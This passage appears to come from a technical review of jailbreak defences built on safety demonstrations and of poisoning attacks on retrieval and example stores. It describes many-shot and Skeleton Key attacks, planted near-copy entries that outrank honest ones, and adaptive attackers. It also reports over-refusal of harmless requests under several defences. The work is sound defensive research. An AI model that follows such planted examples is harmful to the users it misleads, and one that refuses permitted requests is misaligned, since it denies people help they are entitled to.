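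A later example with the same length and the same effect on harmless requests might lower attack success by only half a point. It would prevent $500 of harm and cost $600, so the selector should stop before adding it. Most of that cost comes from over-refusal, without which the example would be worth adding.

Prompt-injection tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash also suggest that lost usefulness can matter more than tokens. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that examples in the system prompt cut attack success by 10%, while examples after the retrieved email cut it by 40% to 80%. But placing examples after the email also lowered the quality score of harmless outputs from 0.29 to as little as 0.12. For most applications, that loss would matter much more than a few hundred extra input tokens. SafeEnd also puts its example late but caused no comparable loss on ordinary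 benchmarks, so an operator would have to measure the effect for each application.

An example can also be worth adding because it reduces over-refusal. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) deals with models that operate a computer and may encounter deceptive pop-up windows. It combines examples of spotting a deception with benign examples, which are meant to prevent false alarms by showing the agent carrying on when nothing is wrong. The benign examples may not stop any attacks, so a selector that counted only the attacks stopped would never choose them. In the stopping rule, they have a negative r, which can justify the tokens they use.

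H is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody can credibly put a dollar value on help with a biological weapon, and any serious estimate would justify almost unlimited tokens. For harms like that, an operator might set a maximum acceptable attack success rate and look for the set of examples that meets it with the fewest tokens.

### Measuring attack success directly

The most direct way to estimate Δ is to run the model on attacks that are not in the store, with and without the example, and have a judge count the harmful answers. This measures what the defender cares about, but it takes two answers and two judgements for every combination of attack and candidate example. Small effects also take many attacks to detect. Reliably detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 18% to 17% takes about 23,000 attacks per condition, or fewer if the tester uses the same attacks in both conditions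 and compares the two results for each attack.

Purohit and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, describe LENS, an earlier method that scores examples for ordinary tasks by their marginal gain in accuracy. They criticise it for needing too many model calls. A defender could do this scoring in advance to decide which examples to store, but not while a user waits for a reply.

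### Change in the probability of refusal

Attack success changes only when an answer flips from harmful to safe. A defender with access to the model's token probabilities could instead check how much an example raises the probability of a refusal. If that probability rises from 2% to 6%, the model will still usually comply, but the example has helped. The check takes one pass over the prompt and needs no judge. It can mislead, since a model may begin with an apology and then comply, or give a safe answer that doesn't begin like a refusal.

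The nearest published method shortens the record of past interactions that an AI agent reads before each decision. In *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Chandra (2026) removed parts of the record and measured how far this shifted the probabilities of the agent's possible actions. They then trained five small predictors on about 2,000 of these measurements to estimate the effect of a removal without running the agent. The selector ranks items by predicted effect, deletes the least important first, and decides at each step how many to keep.

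In a driving simulator, this reduced total token use by 23% to 26% with comparable driving performance. In ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks, it reduced token use by 52% and scored 96.06 on average, compared with 95.50 for the full record.

A defender who copied the method would need a different training target for the predictors. In the driving tests, the predictors learned which items keep the agent's behaviour close to its behaviour with the full record, whether or not that behaviour is good. Safety demonstrations are meant to make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and the full set of examples might not do that best. The ScienceWorld version is a better one to copy, because Li and colleagues trained it on the change in the final score.

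### Similarity as a cheap proxy

Safety Context Retrieval uses similarity search, which needs no extra answers from the model. But similarity is only an indirect sign of an example's value, and it doesn't account for overlap between examples. If the store holds four near copies of the closest refusal, a plain search returns all four.

A common correction, maximal marginal relevance, subtracts a penalty for resemblance to examples already chosen:

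score(e) = λ · sim(e, request) − (1 − λ) · highest sim(e, chosen example)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.7, a near copy that scores 0.89 against the request and 0.98 against a chosen example gets 0.33. A different refusal that scores 0.80 against the request and 0.30 against the chosen example gets 0.47, so the selector takes it.

Similarity also matters less as the number of examples grows. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of selecting up to 200 examples for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a question-sorting task with 50 categories, adding similar examples stopped improving the results after about 50 examples, while adding randomly chosen ones kept helping. Similarity selection adds the closest matches first, so later examples resemble the request less.

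A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't measure how many attacks an example will stop, so the stopping rule can't use it directly. To turn the score into a rough estimate of protection, an operator could group past attacks by their similarity to the nearest stored refusal and measure how often the attacks in each group succeeded.

### Searching sets of examples as a bandit problem

CASE, the method of Purohit and colleagues, searches for good sets of examples with as few model calls as possible. It treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler with limited coins must find the slot machines that pay best, and each play gives only a noisy estimate of a machine's average payout. In CASE, each set of examples is a machine, and a play means running the model with that set on validation questions and recording its accuracy.

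CASE keeps a shortlist of the best sets found so far and a list of challengers. A simple formula predicts the accuracy of any set without running the model. In each round:

1. The best challenger replaces the weakest set on the shortlist if its predicted accuracy is higher.
2. CASE draws new sets at random and adds the most promising to the challengers.
3. It finds the shortlisted set and the challenger that are hardest to tell apart, and runs the model on the set that will best settle the comparison.
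4. It updates the formula with the result.

The search ends when no challenger has a realistic chance of belonging on the shortlist. At answer time, a simple rule builds the prompt from the shortlisted sets, for instance by picking the set most similar to the request. Purohit and colleagues report that their method makes about one-seventh as many model calls as leading earlier methods, with no loss of performance, and performs up to 15.19% better than LENS. A defender could use the same procedure but score sets by the share of attacks that fail instead of by accuracy.

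However, the prediction formula is poorly suited to estimating marginal value. It multiplies each example's average similarity to the validation questions by a learned weight and adds up the results, so an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the set. In the hypothetical store above, refusal B would still look useful after A had been added.

V, Levi and Anand (2026) make this criticism in *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning*, although two of them also worked on CASE. They replace the formula with a small neural network that ranks whole sets for each request, and report accuracy gains of 8% to 16% over bandit methods with additive formulas. They also warn that sets chosen in advance can fail when a new question requires a skill none of the examples shows. Fixed refusals had the same problem with Skeleton Key.

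### Adapting the number of examples to the request

*AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of examples separately for each request. It first ranks the stored examples by relevance. After the first few, it inserts a short question asking whether the model is confident enough to answer, and computes the entropy of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is highest when both answers are equally likely. If it is above a threshold, *AdapShot* adds more examples and repeats the question.

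In one reading-comprehension case, the entropy threshold was 0.65. The entropy stayed above it with 4 to 24 examples and fell to 0.62 with 28, so AdapShot used 28. AdapShot can test several numbers of examples in one pass and saves time by reusing stored computations for the examples.

On Qwen2.5-7B, AdapShot was more accurate on all seven tasks than using any fixed number of examples tested. It was also 2.5 times as fast on average as using 64 examples and 5.3 times as fast as using 512. Adapting the number of examples can help because extra examples use more tokens and sometimes lower accuracy. On a task of matching questions to sentences, accuracy fell from 78% with 256 examples to 67% with 1,024.

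AdapShot's stopping test would be unsafe against many-shot manipulation without changes. Entropy is low whether the model is confident in "Yes" or in "No", so the rule as published would stop in either case. More importantly, a model that hostile examples have steered towards compliance may be fully confident that it can answer, and the selector would then add no refusals. A defender would have to replace the confidence question with a measure of how likely the model is to refuse, and use refusals as examples that raise that probability when the request is harmful.

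### Reusing a fixed block of examples

Golchin and colleagues reduce the computation per example rather than the number of examples. Caching lets a model store its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them as long as that text stays the same. Golchin and colleagues fill most of the prompt with a fixed block of cached examples, chosen at random or to cover different kinds of request, and retrieve only the 20 examples most similar to each new request.

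They estimate the cost from the number of token pairs that the model's attention has to compare:

- For a fully retrieved prompt of n tokens, the cost is proportional to n².
- With c cached tokens, s tokens of retrieved examples and a request of t tokens, it is proportional to c(s + t) + (s + t)².

Suppose a prompt has 100 examples of 100 tokens each and a 50-token request. Retrieving all the examples takes about 101 million attention comparisons. Retrieving 20 and caching 80 takes about 21 million, and caching all 100 takes about 0.5 million. The mixed prompt therefore needs about a fifth as many comparisons as full retrieval, but about 40 times as many as full caching. Golchin and colleagues report that mixed prompts matched or outperformed the strongest selection method in their tests with up to ten times less computation. They calculated the amount of computation rather than measuring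 it, and attention is only part of what a model computes.

Caching would save much less in a defence that uses only four retrieved refusals. It would become useful if an operator wanted dozens of fixed refusals in every prompt, perhaps to cover many kinds of attack, plus one or two retrieved for the request. The fixed refusals would have to come first, because the model can't reuse computations for text that follows something new. They therefore couldn't go after the request, where SafeEnd's refusal was most effective.

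### The third and fourth example in Safety Context Retrieval

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested their defence with two, three and four retrieved refusals, which gives the most direct evidence on what further safety demonstrations add. They ran Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM attacks on the same three models as before. The percentages are consistent with 594 attempts per setting, from 98 Skeleton Key and 100 ReNeLLM prompts on each model. The times come from a different task, MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

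| Refusals | Attack success (%) | Successful attacks of 594 | Retrieval (s) | Generation (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 332 | 0 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 109 | 12.9 | 61.2 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 104 | 13.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 96 | 13.3 | 68.1 | 81.4 |

Most of the protection came from the first two refusals and the written instruction around them, which together stopped 223 attacks. Chen, Wei and colleagues did not test the instruction alone or with one refusal, so the separate value of the first and second refusals is unknown. The third refusal stopped five more attacks, and the fourth stopped another eight. The researchers conclude that the defence improves with more refusals.

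The evidence that adding refusals helps is weak beyond the second. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error for each step would be about four points either way, which is larger than the gains of 0.9 and 1.4 points. Results for individual models also moved in both directions. On Qwen, successful Skeleton Key attacks rose from 34 to 43 with the third refusal and fell to 32 with the fourth. On Mistral, successful ReNeLLM attacks fell from 19 to 12 and then rose to 15.

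Chen, Wei and colleagues probably used the same prompts in every setting, which would allow a more sensitive comparison. Even so, adding the third refusal must have changed at least 23 outcomes, 14 for the better and 9 for the worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. Adding the fourth must have improved at least 17 outcomes and worsened at least 9, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time. Any further changes that cancelled out would weaken the evidence more. Together, the two refusals stopped a net 13 attacks. That could be a real improvement if few outcomes changed between two and four refusals, but confirming it would require the results for each prompt.

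Another reason for caution is that the two sets of ReNeLLM results for four refusals differ by seven attacks, almost as many as the fourth refusal seemed to stop.

The first two refusals also account for most of the added time. They lengthened the run by 25 seconds, about half of it for retrieval, while the third and fourth added less than four seconds each. The retrieval model needed 29 GB of graphics memory, almost as much as the answering model. With four refusals, the run took 66% longer than without a defence, although Chen, Wei and colleagues call the overhead negligible. The percentage could be quite different for attack prompts, which are often longer than multiple-choice questions.

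The first two refusal examples lowered attack success by roughly 1.5 points per added second, and the next two by roughly 0.3. The second pair could still be worth adding. At the invented prices used earlier, a real gain of 2.3 points would prevent $2,300 of harm per million requests for about $200 in tokens. That would justify the extra examples unless they caused more than about 4,200 wrongful refusals. Chen, Wei and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. An operator who already runs the retrieval system could reasonably use four examples, but has no good evidence that four protect better than two.

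### How selection inflates an example's apparent value

Testing many sets of examples and keeping the best is also likely to select a set that scored well partly by luck. The chosen prompt then looks better on the tests used to choose it than it will in use. Li and Long (2026) call this context overfitting in *The Price of Choosing Examples*.

They derive a limit on how large this error can be on average. If someone tries M prompts on the same k test cases and keeps the best, the expected difference between the measured and the true error rate is at most

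√(ln M / (2k))

The limit is 0.18 for 64 prompts and 64 test cases, and it falls to 0.09 with 256 test cases. Suppose a defender tests 64 sets of refusals on 64 attacks, and each set's true rate of letting attacks through is 20%. If the results varied independently, the set with the lowest measured rate would probably show about 9%, and the defender would report an 11-point improvement that doesn't exist.

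Repeated editing also increases the number of candidate prompts. A defender who tries four changes, keeps the best, and does this three times has in effect chosen among up to 64 prompts. Li and Long also prove that the error can come close to the formula's limit in the worst case.

Li and Long tested the theory by having Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini sort bank customers' questions by purpose, with a selector choosing among up to 64 ways of retrieving examples. As predicted, the error shrank with more test questions and grew with more options. They also derived a looser limit on the error that should hold in nearly every trial, which is 0.30 for 64 prompts and 64 test cases. The error stayed within that limit in all 24,000 trials, usually by a wide margin, so ordinary selection may inflate results much less than in the worst case.

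For Safety Context Retrieval, choosing the best of three settings on 198 different prompts could inflate the result by up to 5.3 points on average. The difference between two and four refusals was only 2.3 points. Chen, Wei and colleagues report all three settings, so readers can judge the difference, but an operator who picks four refusals because that setting scored best should expect a gain smaller than 2.3 points.

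The number of test cases can also be misleading. Li and Long show that several passages from one document count as less evidence than the same number of independent passages. By the same reasoning, a defender may learn less from 98 Skeleton Key prompts that share a preamble than from 98 unrelated attacks.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen set again on attacks that weren't used to select it. This removes the inflation, as long as the defender doesn't adjust the set afterward. When fresh attacks are scarce, Li and Long suggest choosing a set at random, with higher probabilities for sets that scored better. In the banking test, this gave a tighter guarantee than always choosing the top-scoring set, and its error rate on new questions was within one percentage point of that set's.

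All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the test cases. An attacker who changes methods after the defender has chosen the examples breaks that assumption, however carefully the defender ran the tests.

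## Attacks on the example store and on the selector

If an application reuses past conversations as examples, outsiders can plant hostile ones in its store, and the selector has to leave them out.

Most research on this problem concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using documents found by a search. One planted document can control the answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) put one passage with hostile instructions among ten retrieved passages, and two small open models gave the attacker's chosen answer 66% to 100% of the time. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, who match attacks by strategy, are a different team.

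### Why similarity can favour a planted example

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planted text must resemble the target request closely enough for the search to return it, and must also mislead the model once it is in the context. A similarity search measures only the resemblance, so it does not check whether the text is misleading.

A search of the example store may compare only the requests, as in Safety Context Retrieval, and return the replies unchecked. An attacker who can guess a user's request could then plant a near copy of it with a harmful reply. If the closest honest example has a similarity of 0.80 to the user's request and the planted example has 0.98, the selector would rank the planted example first.

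A large store offers little protection. A handful of Skeleton Key refusals stood out among 50,000 entries, and a few hostile entries with the same form would also be easy for the search to find. The attacker may not need to guess individual requests. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that cover many queries with a small set of planted texts. In other attacks, the search returns the planted text only when a query contains a particular trigger, so an operator who tests with ordinary requests would probably miss it.

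A defender can check the replies as well. In a store of safety demonstrations, every reply should withhold help, so a classifier can reject any entry with a compliant reply. Checking is harder in a store of ordinary task examples, where most replies should be helpful and the classifier has to recognise the harmful ones.

### DARD and the first tests of retrieved examples

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, compared random and retrieved examples under attack. They tested Llama-2-7B, now an old model, on six text-classification tasks with eight examples in each prompt. They defined attack success as the share of accuracy lost, not how often the model gives harmful answers, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

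Retrieval helped against attacks on the test input, such as typos and substituted synonyms. Attack success averaged 59.0% with random examples and 54.1% with the best of three retrieval methods. Yu and colleagues think related examples help the model interpret the damaged text.

For attacks on the examples, the paper's abstract reports that retrieval raised attack success by 2%, while the main text gives a range of 1% to 6%. The effect depended heavily on the attack. Retrieval raised attack success by 4 to 7 points when the attacker altered the examples' wording and by at most about 2 points when the attacker swapped their labels. It lowered attack success by 3 to 7 points for a variant of the label swap. The average increase across the three attacks and three retrieval methods was less than one point, so the study is weak evidence that models rely too much on retrieved examples.

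These attacks also altered legitimate examples, whereas a planted example can work only if the search retrieves it. In the one attack on the store, Yu and colleagues replaced half of the examples with irrelevant text, which had little effect.

Their remedy, DARD, adds attacked examples to the store. They tested it on a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They took the 7,293 examples that the search had returned for the test questions, ran three input attacks on them, and added the 16,206 altered versions that fooled the model. At first, the search mostly returned several versions of the same example, which lowered both accuracy and robustness. So they allowed only one version of each example per prompt.

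Average attack success was 58.5% for DARD with the best retrieval method, slightly lower than the 60.5% for a model fine-tuned on attacked samples. The paper's headline reduction of 15% compares this result with a different retrieval method without DARD. Adding DARD to the same retrieval method reduced attack success by about 11 points for two methods and 30 for the third.

Yu and colleagues tested DARD only against attacks on the input, and these were the same three attacks they had used to fill the store. Safety Context Retrieval later applied a similar idea to jailbreaks, and Choi and colleagues found that stored entries for some attacks also help against others. But adding good examples doesn't remove hostile ones, so a store that outsiders can write to needs another kind of defence.

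### Answering from each item separately

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues developed, limits how much any one retrieved item can affect the answer. With ten items, it works as follows:

1. The model receives the question ten times, each time with a different item.
2. It writes ten separate answers, or "I don't know" where the item doesn't help.
3. A fixed procedure combines the answers.

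A planted item can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is a majority vote. Suppose an attacker has planted two of the ten items. If the other eight answers split six to two in favor of the correct one, the planted items can raise the runner-up to four votes at most, and the correct answer still wins. If they split five to three, the planted items can force a tie. The vote is safe only if the leading answer is ahead among the other answers by more than the number of planted items.

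This gives a guarantee for each question that meets the condition. It holds whatever the planted items contain, even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the question. When one item in ten was planted, Xiang, Wu and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of the questions in a multiple-choice test. For short written answers, they could guarantee only 26% to 38%, although the attacks they ran succeeded at most 15% of the time. The guarantees disappear when half the items are planted.

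Written answers are harder to combine because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" have to count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer using only those keywords. With ten usable answers and the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in two of them, so an attacker needs two planted items that produce the same keyword. If only five items produce a usable answer, the threshold falls to one, and a single planted item is enough. A higher threshold would exclude more planted keywords, but also more keywords from genuine items.

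Another version chooses each token of the answer by adding up the probabilities that the model gives each candidate in the ten separate runs. Suppose the runs with the eight clean items give the correct token an average probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, for totals of 5.6 and 1.6. The two planted items can add at most 2 to the runner-up, so the correct token still has the higher total, 5.6 to 3.6.

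### Keeping a consistent subset

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each item, but uses these answers to decide which items to keep. A small language model compares every pair of answers and marks contradictions. The selector then finds the largest set of items whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked items. The answering model reads all the chosen items together.

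This preserves more information than a list of keywords. In a test where Llama-3.2-3B wrote short biographies, ReliabilityRAG scored 73 out of 100 without an attack, about the same as plain retrieval, while the keyword version of RobustRAG scored 56. ReliabilityRAG was also more accurate when several items were planted. With four planted items out of ten, all at the lowest ranks, Mistral-7B answered about 52% of questions correctly using ReliabilityRAG and 26% using the keyword version of RobustRAG.

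Suppose again that two of ten items are planted, and that the eight honest items agree with one another and contradict both planted ones. Of the 45 pairs, 16 contain a contradiction, and the largest consistent set is the eight honest items. If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and the honest items all agree, the selector finds exactly the honest set whenever fewer than half the items are planted.

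Shen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an imperfect detector. The chance that a planted item gets through falls exponentially as the number of items grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted, the detector's error rates are low, and its errors are independent. Two planted items in ten meet the limit of a fifth, but the proof requires more than ten items, so the researchers used simulations for ten. The simulated detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. Planted items rarely got through until there were more than about three.

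The assumption of independent errors is doubtful because eight honest answers to a factual question are much alike. If the detector misses the contradiction between a planted answer and one of them, it will probably miss the other seven too. With a 20% chance of missing each contradiction, the planted answer's chance of avoiding detection could therefore be close to 20%, compared with about 1 in 400,000 if the errors were independent.

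The preference for higher-ranked items is also risky in an example store. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability because developers have spent decades making web search engines resistant to manipulation. In a store ranked by similarity, a planted near copy of the query would come first, and the rule for ties would favour it. A record of who wrote or reviewed each entry would be a better measure of reliability.

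For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two items, get an answer from each sample, and look for the largest consistent set of answers. If planted items make up a tenth of the sampling weight, 81% of samples should be free of them, and the chance that at least half are clean is at least 97.9%. With two planted items among ten of equal weight, only 64% of samples should be clean, and the lower bound on the chance that at least half are clean falls to 54%, although the true chance is about 94%.

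Both methods need more computation than plain retrieval. The table lists their requirements for ten items, with the times the two teams measured on small open models.

| Method | Answers written by the model | Pairs compared | Time relative to plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RobustRAG, majority vote | 10 | 0 | 1.6 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 11 | 0 | 1.9–3.7 |
| RobustRAG, token probabilities | 10 or 11 in parallel | 0 | 1.2–2.9 |
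| ReliabilityRAG | 11 | 45 | 3.6–3.7 |

The time rises by much less than the number of answers because each separate prompt is short and the model can process them together.

### From factual answers to refusals

Both teams tested factual questions and biographies, where the honest items support the same answer. Their guarantees may also hold for refusals, depending on how the defender counts the answers.

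Generating a separate answer from each retrieved example is a natural defence against many-shot manipulation through the store, because each prompt contains only one stored entry. But if the attacker puts the hostile examples in the user's message, they appear in all ten prompts, and separating the retrieved examples gives no protection.

The majority vote used for retrieved documents also works for retrieved examples if a judge labels each answer as a refusal or a harmful answer. If two of ten examples are planted and the model refuses with each of the eight honest ones, the vote produces a refusal whatever the planted examples contain. But this guarantee covers only the planted examples. If the request includes a jailbreak that works despite the honest examples, the model may give a harmful answer with seven of those eight, and the vote will then reliably produce a harmful answer. An honest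 document usually contains the fact the model needs, whereas an example of a refusal only makes a refusal more likely. The defender therefore needs to know how often the model refuses when it sees just one example.

Both defences discard "I don't know" answers so that irrelevant items don't count. This could also cause trouble, because a refusal looks similar. A filter that confused the two would discard the eight safe answers and keep the two harmful ones, and the selector would then choose exactly the planted examples. A defender must therefore make sure that refusals count as answers.

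ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check has a related weakness. "I can't help with that" and a set of harmful instructions aren't conflicting factual claims, so a detector trained on factual statements might not mark them as a contradiction. A classifier that labels answers as safe or harmful would solve this, but the largest consistent set would then be whichever group of answers is larger.

The guarantees also require a limit on the number of planted items. Getting several hostile pages into the top ten of a web search is difficult, but an attacker can easily add ten entries to an open example store. A selector could allow at most one example per contributor, much as DARD allows one version of each example. The attacker would then need ten accounts to fill a ten-example prompt.

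Answering from one example at a time also loses the benefit of seeing several together. RobustRAG can group items, but this weakens the protection. Ten examples in groups of up to three make four groups, and two planted examples could corrupt half of them.

An attacker might also plant refusals in a store of ordinary task examples to make the application refuse harmless requests. A majority vote limits this attack in the same way, as long as the model answers the request when it is given examples the attacker did not plant.

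### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. An attacker who also knew the contents of the store could see which kinds of attack have no matching refusals. Keeping the store secret may not be enough, because Tran and colleagues describe attacks that extract retrieved text through ordinary queries or test whether a particular document is in the collection.

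An attacker who knows the similarity measure can estimate how high an entry would rank before planting it. According to Tran and colleagues, some attacks need access to the retrieval model's internals, while others need only the service that computes embeddings or observations of what the system retrieves. Hiding the embedding model therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

A fixed example lets an attacker practise against the exact text of the defence. An attack that beats SafeEnd on a private copy of an open model will probably also work on an operator's copy. Retrieved examples change with the request, which makes practice harder unless the attacker also has the store.

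Xiang, Wu and colleagues warn that testing with a weak attack overestimates robustness, and that stronger adaptive attacks have overturned claims for many earlier defences. A sound test should give the attacker the defence's code, examples and store, and let the attacker improve the attack against the defended system rather than only replay prompts that worked on an undefended model. The tester should report how many attempts and planted entries the attacker was allowed, since a defence that survives ten attempts may fail after ten thousand. For many-shot manipulation, the test must also vary the number and length of the hostile examples. Measuring over-refusal at the same settings would show whether the defence works only because the model refuses almost everything.

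The tester should also count both the planted examples that get past the selector and the harmful answers that result, because one can rise while the other falls. Shen and colleagues designed planted answers that avoid contradicting the correct one and tested them on Mistral-7B with fifty retrieved items. When the planted item ranked first, it got past the selector for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Yet the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 55.2% to 57.8%, because the less direct wording misled the model less. When the planted item ranked last, either kind got through for only 0.8% of questions. The high rates at the top rank matter for example stores because a planted near copy would usually rank there.

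Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof does not cover items that seem harmless alone but become harmful when combined with others. ReliabilityRAG is vulnerable to such items because it puts the items it selects back into a single prompt. RobustRAG's guarantees still hold when it processes items one at a time, because the model never reads two of them together.

Of these defences, RobustRAG has the strongest evidence against adaptive attackers, because its guarantees cover every attack that stays within the assumed number of planted items. ReliabilityRAG has passed one adaptive test, which its developers ran on a single model and dataset. In the main experiments on safety demonstrations, Safety Context Retrieval faced no attack that adapts to its store, and SafeEnd faced none designed to defeat it. The low attack success rates against both defences could therefore rise considerably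 once attackers know how the defences work.

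## Efficiency against defence strength

With ten retrieved items, RobustRAG makes the model answer at least ten times, while SafeEnd adds sixteen words to the prompt. To choose between defences this different, an operator has to compare the total overhead of each defence with how well it stops attacks.

### Costs and strength

Input tokens and delay are the easiest overheads to measure. Retrieval also needs memory for the embedding model. Any defence can make the model less accurate at ordinary tasks or lead it to refuse harmless requests.

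Safety Context Retrieval places its examples before the user's text, so changing the examples invalidates the cached computations for everything after them. If a user adds 100 tokens to a 20,000-token conversation and the selector puts new refusals at the start, the model has to process more than 20,000 tokens instead of about 100. The selector could avoid this by keeping the refusals it chose for the first message, but they might not suit an attack that starts later. SafeEnd's refusal comes after the conversation, so nearly all the cached computations remain usable. Neither paper reports how its method affects caching.

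To judge a defence's strength, an operator needs the attack success rate for each type of attack and, for many-shot attacks, at each number of shots, because an average hides these differences. Suppose one defence lets through 10% of each of two attacks, and another lets through none of the first and 20% of the second. Their averages are equal, but an attacker who can choose the attack will succeed twice as often against the second defence. Safety Context Retrieval let through 9.4% of attacks on average across seven attacks and three models, but 32.6% of Skeleton Key attacks on Qwen.

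Low attack success rates are also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who tried fifty times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An operator who cares only about those measures then has no reason to use the dominated one. When neither dominates, the choice depends on how much the operator values each measure.

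### What SafeEnd costs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the delay that each defence added to a 64-shot prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows these delays alongside attack success on HarmBench and the average score on seven tests of ordinary ability, including mathematics, science and long documents.

| Defence | Added delay (s) | Training (hours) | Many-shot success (%) | Average task score |
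|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 63.5 | 33.9 |
| SafeEnd | 0.05 | 0 | 4.2 | 33.6 |
| In-Context Defense, ten refusals | 0.3 | 0 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.9 | 0 | 56.5 | 33.5 |
| Goal prioritisation | 7.5 | 0 | 52.0 | 32.8 |
| MTSA | – | 5.5 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| MUSE | – | 4.2 | 25.0 | 32.1 |

The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a string of random characters. Many-shot attacks consist of ordinary sentences, which may be why the filter stopped so few of them. As tested here, goal prioritisation generates five candidate answers and ranks them.

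Of the four defences that need no training, SafeEnd has the lowest attack success and delay, and it matches or beats the others' scores on every task and model tested. However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the other three. SafeEnd doesn't beat MTSA or MUSE on every measure, because they retrain the model and so add no tokens to its prompts.

The 7.5 seconds for goal prioritisation seems to depend on the implementation. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* tested a version that added about 740 input tokens, and it took slightly less time than no defence on Llama-3.1-8B.

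SafeEnd lowered all 28 task scores, seven on each of four models, by at most 0.7 points each. If the changes were due to chance, some scores would probably have risen, so the small loss is likely real.

Over-refusal also rose in every test with SafeEnd. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. Retraining with MUSE raised Llama's XSTest rate much more, to 28.0%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe SafeEnd's rates as close to those of the undefended model, but the OKTest increase on Qwen amounts to 16 more wrongful refusals per 1,000 questions.

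### Task scores with retrieved refusals

Safety Context Retrieval has less consistent effects. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested programming with HumanEval, school mathematics with GSM8K, and general knowledge with MMLU. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with four retrieved refusals.

| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6 → 57.3 | 82.3 → 80.2 | 62.6 → 63.2 |
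| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 78.7 | 82.9 → 79.8 | 70.7 → 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 45.8 → 47.4 | 56.5 → 56.8 |

The average programming score rose only because Qwen's gain was larger than Llama's loss. Qwen solved about 19 more of HumanEval's 164 problems, and Llama solved about 7 fewer. The researchers left out Mistral, which solved almost none of the problems.

Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute the changes to random variation and mistakenly call Llama's lower GSM8K score an improvement. Chance could explain Llama's lower programming score, but it is a less convincing explanation for Qwen's higher one. The researchers also cut off every answer at 256 tokens, so if the retrieved refusals made Qwen write shorter answers, they could have raised its score without improving its programming. Retrieved refusals therefore have no clear overall effect on ordinary ability, but the full results are less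 reassuring than the averages.

### Eleven defences compared

*When LLM Defenses Backfire*, published in July 2026, compares eleven defences on six small open models. It covers In-Context Defense but not SafeEnd or Safety Context Retrieval. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless requests are everyday questions from the Open Assistant collection, and the health questions are multiple choice.

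| Defence | Unsafe requests answered (%) | Harmless requests fully refused (%) | GSM8K correct (%) | Health questions correct (%) | Time relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.6 | 81 | 53 | 1.00 |
| In-Context Defense | 6.5 | 4.3 | 81 | 36 | 0.81 |
| Self-reminder | 3.0 | 2.8 | 48 | 15 | 0.90 |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0 | 42.9 | 81 | 53 | 1.08 |
| Self-Defend | 1.5 | 4.4 | 81 | 14 | 1.08 |
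| SmoothLLM | 7.0 | 1.6 | 55 | 51 | 6.02 |

Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering, was the most effective defence against unsafe requests, but it reduced accuracy on the health questions to 14%. These questions come from MMLU-Pro and have up to ten answer options each, so 14% is little better than guessing. The defence may have stopped the model from answering in the expected form. On Mistral-7B, Self-Defend lowered the share of unsafe requests answered from 28% to 1%, but the model also refused 81% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

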